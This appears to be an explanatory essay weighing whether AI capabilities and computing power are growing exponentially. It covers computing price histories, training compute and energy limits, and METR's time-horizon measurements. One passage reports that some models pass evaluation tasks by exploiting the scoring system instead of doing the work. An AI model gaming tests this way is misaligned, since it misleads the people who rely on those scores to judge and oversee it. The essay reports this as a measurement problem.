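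Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines to suit electric power. Companies also discover many of a product's faults only by using it, which is why self-driving cars needed years of testing on real roads. They expect the longest delays in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill and regulators demand evidence.

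In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, giving laws and institutions time to adjust, while people spend more of their work directing and checking AI systems. They also doubt that superhuman ability is possible in many practical tasks. For example, they think skilled people already forecast political events almost as accurately as possible, because chance limits how predictable those events are.

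In late 2025 they joined the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, to write down what the two sides agreed on. Both accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. This considerably narrows the dispute with Chace, who also expects little to change until machines can do every paid task. He differs mainly on how soon that will happen and how quickly employers will act on it.

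The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. A company that builds a better research tool is also its first user, and doesn't need a hospital, regulator or customer to approve it. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop a software feedback loop inside a few companies unless they ran out of money, though it would delay the effects of the resulting systems on everyone else.

### Doubts about growth and doubts about consequences

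Thorstad and Modis doubt that the growth will last, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that its consequences will be sudden. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that automating AI research could plausibly make capabilities grow exponentially, but denies that this is enough to produce an AI that outperforms people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Automated researchers might therefore keep improving at whatever their tests score, but improve much less at anything the tests leave out.

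A new record on a test of AI ability is therefore evidence against Modis, but hardly touches Narayanan and Kapoor. Thorstad's arguments, for their part, barely touch the economic claims. Sevilla put it to him that standard growth models predict accelerating output if AI can replace most workers, even when ideas get harder to find. Thorstad replied that he had written about the technological singularity and was happy to leave the economic one to economists, most of whom he considered sceptical. (Both men meant runaway economic growth, which is a different thing from Chace's loss of paid work.)

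Recent models have weakened some of the older doubts about growth. In 2024 Thorstad wrote that no one had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. The time horizon is now a serious candidate, although it measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, rather than intelligence itself. Thorstad also suggested measuring intelligence with ARC, a set of puzzles that test how efficiently a system learns new skills. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, the best models of 2026 solve nearly all of the original set. A score capped at 100 per cent can't show exponential growth, but ARC results no longer support the view that progress is slow.

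An argument from the debate over Chalmers's 2010 paper has held up less well. Chalmers reports that the engineer Igor Aleksander thought no one could design a machine more intelligent than people without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the mind. Companies have since trained systems that beat most people at mathematics and programming, though the companies had neither. These systems are not yet better than people at everything, but incomplete knowledge of the mind has limited them much less than Aleksander expected.

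The arguments about diminishing returns and bottlenecks are nearly as strong as before, because they concern what happens after AI takes over its own development, which has barely begun. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by making weaker claims. *rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but describes it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in dangerous ways. Such defenders and Thorstad now disagree largely about how far a burst of self-improvement would go before it slowed, which depends partly on how much computing power is available.

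## How long computing power has grown exponentially, and how long it can

The longest record of exponential growth that forecasts about AI draw on comes from the price of computation. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. After inflation, the price of one unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

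That is almost 43 halvings in 156 years, or one every 3.7 years on average. But nearly all of them came after the mid-1940s, and Nordhaus used a statistical test to date the break in the trend to 1944. Before the Second World War, the best machines were ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. They were also expensive, so computing on a typical device from 1900 to 1939 still cost about a fifth as much as computing by hand. The figures from before 1945 may contain large errors.

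An average across such a break can be misleading. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft of the study, reports growth of 30 to 35 per cent a year for a century, but estimates that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the hundred years before the war. On these figures, the exponential trend that Kurzweil traces back to 1900 is only about eighty years old.

After World War II, the price of computing halved every 1.9 years until 1980 and every 1.1 years from then until 2006. Progress was uneven, with a halving taking about three years in the decade after 1975 and less than one year in the decade after 1985.

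### Transistors and prices

Transistor counts have followed Moore's law closely. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per processor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

Until about 2004, smaller transistors used less power, so engineers could put twice as many on a chip without making it run hotter. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, then failed. Heat stopped engineers from raising clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second), so they added more processing cores to each chip instead. Extra cores help with work that can be split into parallel tasks, but do little for a task whose steps must happen in order.

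Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using the prices of chips rather than whole computers. They found that the price of computing on general-purpose processors fell much more slowly after 2005 and hardly at all after 2015. It fell faster on graphics processors, which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia and others had developed these for video and games, but they also suit AI, because most of the calculations in training a model can run in parallel. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023.

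| What a dollar buys | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 1.45-fold | 1.9 years |
| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 1.90-fold | 1.1 years |
| General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 1.23-fold | 3.4 years |
| General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 1.03-fold | 21 years |
| Graphics processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 1.39-fold | 2.1 years |
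| Graphics processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 1.21-fold | 3.7 years |
| AI chips (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

The 21-year figure is an average of four tests, and in one of them the price rose. Without that test, the doubling time would be about eight years, which is still very slow by historical standards.

AI chips are now improving about as fast as computers did between 1945 and 1980, but more slowly than computers did in the following 25 years. The data on AI chips cover only about three years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

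### Fifteen years of much faster growth

For about fifteen years, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, has grown far faster than chips have improved. Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that until about 2010 it doubled roughly every twenty months, much like the number of transistors on a chip. Since 2010 it has grown 4.4-fold a year, doubling about every six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90 per cent interval from fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

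Most other estimates are close to these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold growth a year, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which fits a line through twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026, gives only 3.5-fold. In a ten-year forecast, 3.5-fold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 280,000, while fivefold growth multiplies it by almost 10 million.

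Rising budgets account for most of this growth. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives about 5.2-fold annual growth in the computing power used for training. Companies have bought more chips, linked them into larger clusters and run them for longer.

The growth looks faster still after allowing for better algorithms, which let a company reach the same performance with less computing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, multiply the three sources of growth into what they call effective compute:

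| Source of growth | Rate per year | Length of the record | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.5-fold | six decades | 17% |
| Higher spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | one decade | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | one decade | 45% |

The three rates multiply to 11.25-fold, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. The last column shows each rate's share of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Better chips, the trend with a long history, account for only a sixth of it. They alone would double effective compute about every twenty months, whereas the three trends together double it about every three and a half months.

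### The least certain of the three rates

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much computing is needed to reach it in different years. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs. Since then, the number of operations the best methods need to match it has fallen by about a factor of three each year.

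The estimates for language models are less certain because the record is shorter. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of sixfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range from twofold to sixfold. Over ten years, twofold annual growth compounds to about a thousandfold, and sixfold growth to about 60 million-fold. Any forecast of effective compute is at least this uncertain, even if the future number of chips is known.

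The prices customers pay have fallen even faster. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by an estimated factor of 5 to 13 a year. But prices also fall when companies compete harder or serve their models more efficiently, so these figures overstate the progress in algorithms.

The three sources of growth also depend on one another. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training experimental models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. If spending on chips stopped growing, progress in algorithms might slow too.

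### What another decade of doubling would require

Electricity gives the simplest check on how long this can continue. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Suppose the power of the largest data centre doubled every year:

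1. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 3.5 million megawatts.
2. This is about 3,400 times the capacity of New Carlisle.
3. Twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096, so a single data centre would use as much electricity as the whole world does now in just under twelve years, or by late 2038.

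Better measurements would hardly change the date. Epoch AI thinks its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and an error of that size would move the date by about six months. Slower growth would change it more. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch AI's list of projects under construction, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That implies a doubling about every sixteen months, which would put the date at around 2042.

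More efficient chips would allow computing to grow faster than its power supply, but not by enough. The number of calculations computers could perform per joule of energy doubled about every nineteen months in the second half of the twentieth century, and about every two and a half years after 2000.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* projects the growth of training compute to 2035. The largest training run that year would take about 10³¹·⁴ operations if compute grows 3.5-fold a year, 10³²·¹ if it grows 4.2-fold, and 10³⁵·⁵ if it grows tenfold, the optimistic case. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, which need over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that.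 By a rough calculation, all the electricity the world generates in a year would power a run of about 7 × 10³¹ operations at this efficiency. If energy efficiency keeps doubling as fast as it has since 2000, the same electricity would power about eleven times as many operations by 2035.

The slowest scenario would then take about 3 per cent of the world's electricity for a year, and the middle one 17 per cent. The fastest would take more than four hundred years' worth. So even 4.2-fold growth, which is below most estimates of the recent trend, could hardly last more than another decade without far more efficient chips or an enormous increase in the world's power supply.

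Spending reaches its limit sooner. Tom's Hardware added up company plans after the first quarter of 2026 and put that year's investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, not all of it for AI. That is about 0.6 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. If this investment grew 2.5-fold a year, as hardware spending has over the past decade, it would be nearly 4 per cent of world output after two years and 24 per cent after four, about as much as the world now invests in everything. It would exceed all world output during the sixth year. At 77 per cent a year, the increase Tom's Hardware reports for 2026, this would take nine years.

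Effective compute could keep growing even if spending levelled off tomorrow. On Genewein and colleagues' conservative assumptions, better chips and algorithms could still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That may be enough for Chace's economic singularity. A slowdown is a bigger problem for forecasts that need ever larger training runs to produce ever more capable models.

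*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how much such forecasts rely on spending. It estimates that once AI systems match people at research, AI's total research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. This is a tenfold gain from running models more efficiently, multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from having more computing power to run them on. The estimate assumes that current trends last until AI reaches the human level. If that took ten years, the hardware trend would probably have ended.

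### Signs of a slowdown before 2030

These calculations give outer limits, and growth could slow well before it reaches them. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch AI thinks the main trends are likely to continue through 2030. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both views.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, and that source of growth is almost certain to run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical maximum, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a company that spent longer on one model would finish with an outdated one. The computing power of the hardware behind the largest runs has grown only about 2.4-fold a year, hardly faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips.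 Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute could therefore slow from fivefold a year to nearer 2.4-fold, unless companies buy hardware faster or use a larger share of it for training, which they can do only until that share reaches 100 per cent.

The supply of AI chips is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than before. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, a supplier of AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s,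 compared with about 15 million worldwide in January.

The leading AI supercomputers doubled in performance every nine months and in cost every thirteen months, according to a 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity on a single site has risen faster, doubling every seven months. At that pace it would grow about twelvefold in the 2.1 years that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build. A company trying to keep up must therefore commit to a site with about twelve times the capacity of today's largest before it knows whether today's will be profitable. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lengthening lead times of this kind would slow the growth of computing power.

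The construction plans fit that argument. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 site in Memphis to set a record in July with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and no other site to beat it until October 2027. It expected the largest site in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6.5 million by then. Such forecasts tend to be too low, though, because they omit sites that companies have not yet begun or revealed. Colossus 2 had also reached 1.5 million by November.

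Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. This can continue for years if lenders expect AI to be profitable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that revenue at the major AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year, about as fast as spending on hardware. If revenue growth fell well below that, lenders would have reason to stop lending, even with plenty of power and chips available.

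For now, electricity is more a local constraint than a global one. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's use and around 1 per cent of the world's supply. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt to one place quickly. More efficient chips may not help much, because people use more computing when it is cheaper. O'Neill and colleagues call this the rebound effect and propose legal caps on AI's use of resources. If governments adopted such caps, growth could stop for political reasons long before it reached a physical limit.

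Training data is the constraint with the least evidence on either side. Companies may run out of high-quality human-written text, but Genewein and colleagues think models could learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations or in the real world. They consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade.

Growth in training compute will probably slow before 2030, mostly because training runs cannot keep getting longer. The evidence does not show that the slowdown will begin in 2027. It also does not show that AI would improve more slowly as a result, since Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

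### Whether another technology will take over

The shift from general-purpose to graphics processors is a good test of Kurzweil's reply that a successor will get round such limits, because it happened after he made the argument. Graphics processors did come into wide use for AI at about the time the older chips were slowing down. But on Coyle and Hampton's figures, they improved more slowly than computers had between 1980 and 2006, and then their improvement slowed too.

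The new chips also helped only those who could use them. Coyle and Hampton had no reliable figures on how much of the world's computing had moved to graphics processors, so they tried several assumptions. The combined price of computing fell by only about 4 per cent a year after 2015 if that share grew by 10 per cent a year from 1 per cent in 2006, and by about 17 per cent a year if it grew by 30 per cent.

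Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, whereas Coyle and Hampton's rates for graphics processors imply a gain of only about seventyfold between 2006 and 2022. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the machines compared and the precision of the calculations. Coyle and Hampton count only operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas AI chips save time and energy by using shorter, less precise ones. That is a real gain for AI, but engineers can halve the length of a 32-bit number only five times before reaching a single bit.

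A new kind of chip would be good evidence for Kurzweil if it sold in large numbers and kept lowering the cost of a calculation at the old rate for ten years or more after graphics processors had levelled off. It would also have to use much less energy per calculation, since power is becoming a limit too. A promising laboratory result would not be enough, and neither would larger data centres or training runs, which a company can get by spending more. New methods of making chips also need new factories, and the cost of a factory has tended to double about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows.

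Even a successor that met this test would not by itself sustain the recent growth in AI training compute. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, chips would have to improve fivefold a year to maintain that growth, and no computing technology since 1850 has sustained anything close to that rate. In the best decade in Nordhaus's record, from 1985 to 1995, a dollar bought about 2.1 times as much computing each year as the year before.

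## Whether the length of tasks AI completes has grown exponentially

Computing power is an input to AI, and it can grow exponentially even if the resulting systems improve much more slowly. The best-known evidence on what the systems can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks they can complete, so its record is the nearest equivalent to the early endurance records in flying.

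### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. They find it in five steps:

1. They collect tasks that a computer can score automatically. The 2025 suite had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes a person three seconds and asks which of four files is a shell script. Another takes eight hours and asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests share-trading strategies.
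2. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.
3. They run each model about eight times on each task and record every run as a success or a failure.
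4. For each model, they fit a curve that gives the chance of success at every task length, and read off the length at which it crosses 50 per cent.
5. They plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The success curve is a logistic function:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The constant β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. If they are five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

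The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results. The chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

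### From a few minutes to at least 16 hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which in January re-estimated 14 of 33 models on a new set of tasks. Anthropic gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, which is just over eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

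In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in fitting the success curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high. But if task length doubles every four months, a 20 per cent cut equals only about five weeks of progress.

Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any single model's horizon, which is much less certain. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. A suite with unusually easy or hard tasks therefore raises or lowers every model's horizon together, which hardly changes the doubling time.

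METR calls its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

Cheating makes the newest values even less certain. METR checks for runs in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In June 2026, it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring such runs, and considered none of them robust.

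METR has since relied more on other tests. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Their update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite and shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

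### A rising growth rate or one faster stretch

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| 2019 to the January 2026 table | 196 days |
| 2023 to the January 2026 table | 131 days |
| 2024 to the January 2026 table | 89 days |
| Later readings in 2026 | about four months |

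The fall from 207 to 89 days could reflect a single change of pace rather than super-exponential growth, because the periods overlap. Suppose the horizon doubled every 207 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days for the next two years. The average doubling time from 2023 through 2025 would be about 110 days, which is between the two even though the pace changed only once.

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days, whereas super-exponential growth should have kept shortening it. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon, and in June Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months". These estimates don't use exactly the same data or success rate as the January table, so they don't prove that growth slowed. The March correction explains little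 of the difference, because it removes at most a third of a doubling from the roughly eight since the start of 2024.

Growth does seem to have sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, notes that the 2019–2025 trend would have put the best model at a task length of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

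The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Companies improve such models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and then about tenfold a year. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute. A company that raised that share from 1 to 50 per cent, for example, would use fifty times as much compute for reinforcement learning, but it could not repeat that increase without a much larger total.

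Some evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If this feedback continues, the doubling time could start to fall again.

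Outsiders cannot properly check that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also concerns one company and a different scale, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the study as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Reinforcement learning caused part of the speed-up by making progress easier, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow automated research later.

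Measuring tasks by how long they take people may have exaggerated some of the earlier growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

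GPT-4 was near the bottom of that easy stretch in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by February 2025, so some of the growth between them was easier than a straight line on METR's chart suggests. After that stretch, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 in a year, doubling every three to four months. On these results, the easy stretch can't fully explain the faster pace since 2024.

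Growth in the length of tasks AI completes most likely moved to a faster rate around 2024 and has stayed roughly exponential since. The evidence for the faster rate covers a short period and comes mostly from reasoning models.

### An S-curve that stopped too soon

METR's data once supported the view that growth was slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, months before the paper was published in February 2026. METR had also tried an S-curve, but its fit put the inflection point far in the future.

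A standard S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the date of the inflection also sets a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, gives METR's time horizons from around that time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was at about 100 minutes in early June, horizons should never rise much above 3 hours 20 minutes.

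Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, with a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, more than three times the ceiling.

METR changed its tasks, which makes this comparison slightly unfair. GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite but 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one, an increase of 56 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five and a quarter hours. Claude Opus 4.5 is close to that ceiling, but Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high and Mythos Preview at least three times as high, so the single S-curve still failed within months.

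Part of the reason is how Ge and colleagues fitted their curve. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR used the logarithms of the horizons. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. A curve that put it at one minute would be nearly five doublings too high, but the error in seconds would be only 58. A 10 per cent error on GPT-5's horizon is about 14 minutes, which counts roughly 200 times as much once squared. The few newest models therefore largely determined the shape of the curve.

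This also explains why the S-curve seemed to fit so well. Its typical error was about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR's line was not meant to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues themselves say the comparison is unfair. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. METR makes a related argument against fitting S-curves at this stage, which is that when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different predicted ceilings.

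Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so the growth rate of a product of S-curves depends on how many of them are still rising. If three equally fast technologies start together and level off one after another, growth drops to two thirds of its initial rate, then to one third, then almost to zero. The product can keep growing exponentially only if new technologies replace the ones that level off.

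Kurzweil's account of computing has the same structure. He expects the next S-curve to arrive in time, while Ge and colleagues think nothing guarantees it.

In the S-curve fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. Since an S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, the model allows roughly one more doubling of the horizon from mid-2026, while METR's trend has no limit. METR's November update favours the exponential, but at four months per doubling, the horizon would have doubled only about once between mid-2026 and then. Another year of data on longer tasks should distinguish the two forecasts, unless a new technology appears, which both could accommodate.

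### How the horizon compares with real work

A 50 per cent success rate would be useless for most paid work. An 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth as long, and Kwa and colleagues thought they had too few tasks to measure a 95 per cent horizon with confidence. Their formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. If the curve keeps its usual slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent has these others:

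| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 95% | about half an hour |
| 99% | under 5 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve into a range where METR has little data, but they show why a model that can sometimes do two days of work may be unable to take over a job made up of half-hour tasks. A lower success rate matters less if a person can easily check the result and run the model again.

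*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether a simpler rule explains why success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, much as a radioactive substance decays. The 80 per cent horizon would then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. In METR's results, the 50 per cent horizon is four to six times the 80 per cent horizon, so models fail more often on short tasks than this rule implies. Some tasks that are quick for people, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, which might account for part of the difference.

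The length of tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent reliability doubled every 204 days in the 2025 paper, nearly the same rate as at 50 per cent. Requiring greater reliability therefore delays the date at which a model reaches a given task length, but doesn't change the shape of the growth. If task length doubles every four months, a fivefold gap between the two measures means a delay of about nine months.

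Most of METR's tasks are software tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. AISI found a similar trend in its own hacking tests, and in 2026 models did better than the trend since 2024 predicted. But hacking tasks also have clear results, so these tests provide little evidence about work that requires judgement.

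Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as whether conditions changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace as on the less messy ones. Later work at METR found that success also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real tasks from work on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio holds more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take an experienced employee one to three hours.

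Figures from inside OpenAI fit that range. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of its research tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing METR's success curve through the geometric midpoints of the two groups allows a rough comparison with METR. The estimated 50 per cent horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It therefore doubled every five months, close to METR's pace, but from a much lower starting point. The contractors' slower times may explain some of the gap in level, if OpenAI's estimates assume staff who know the project.

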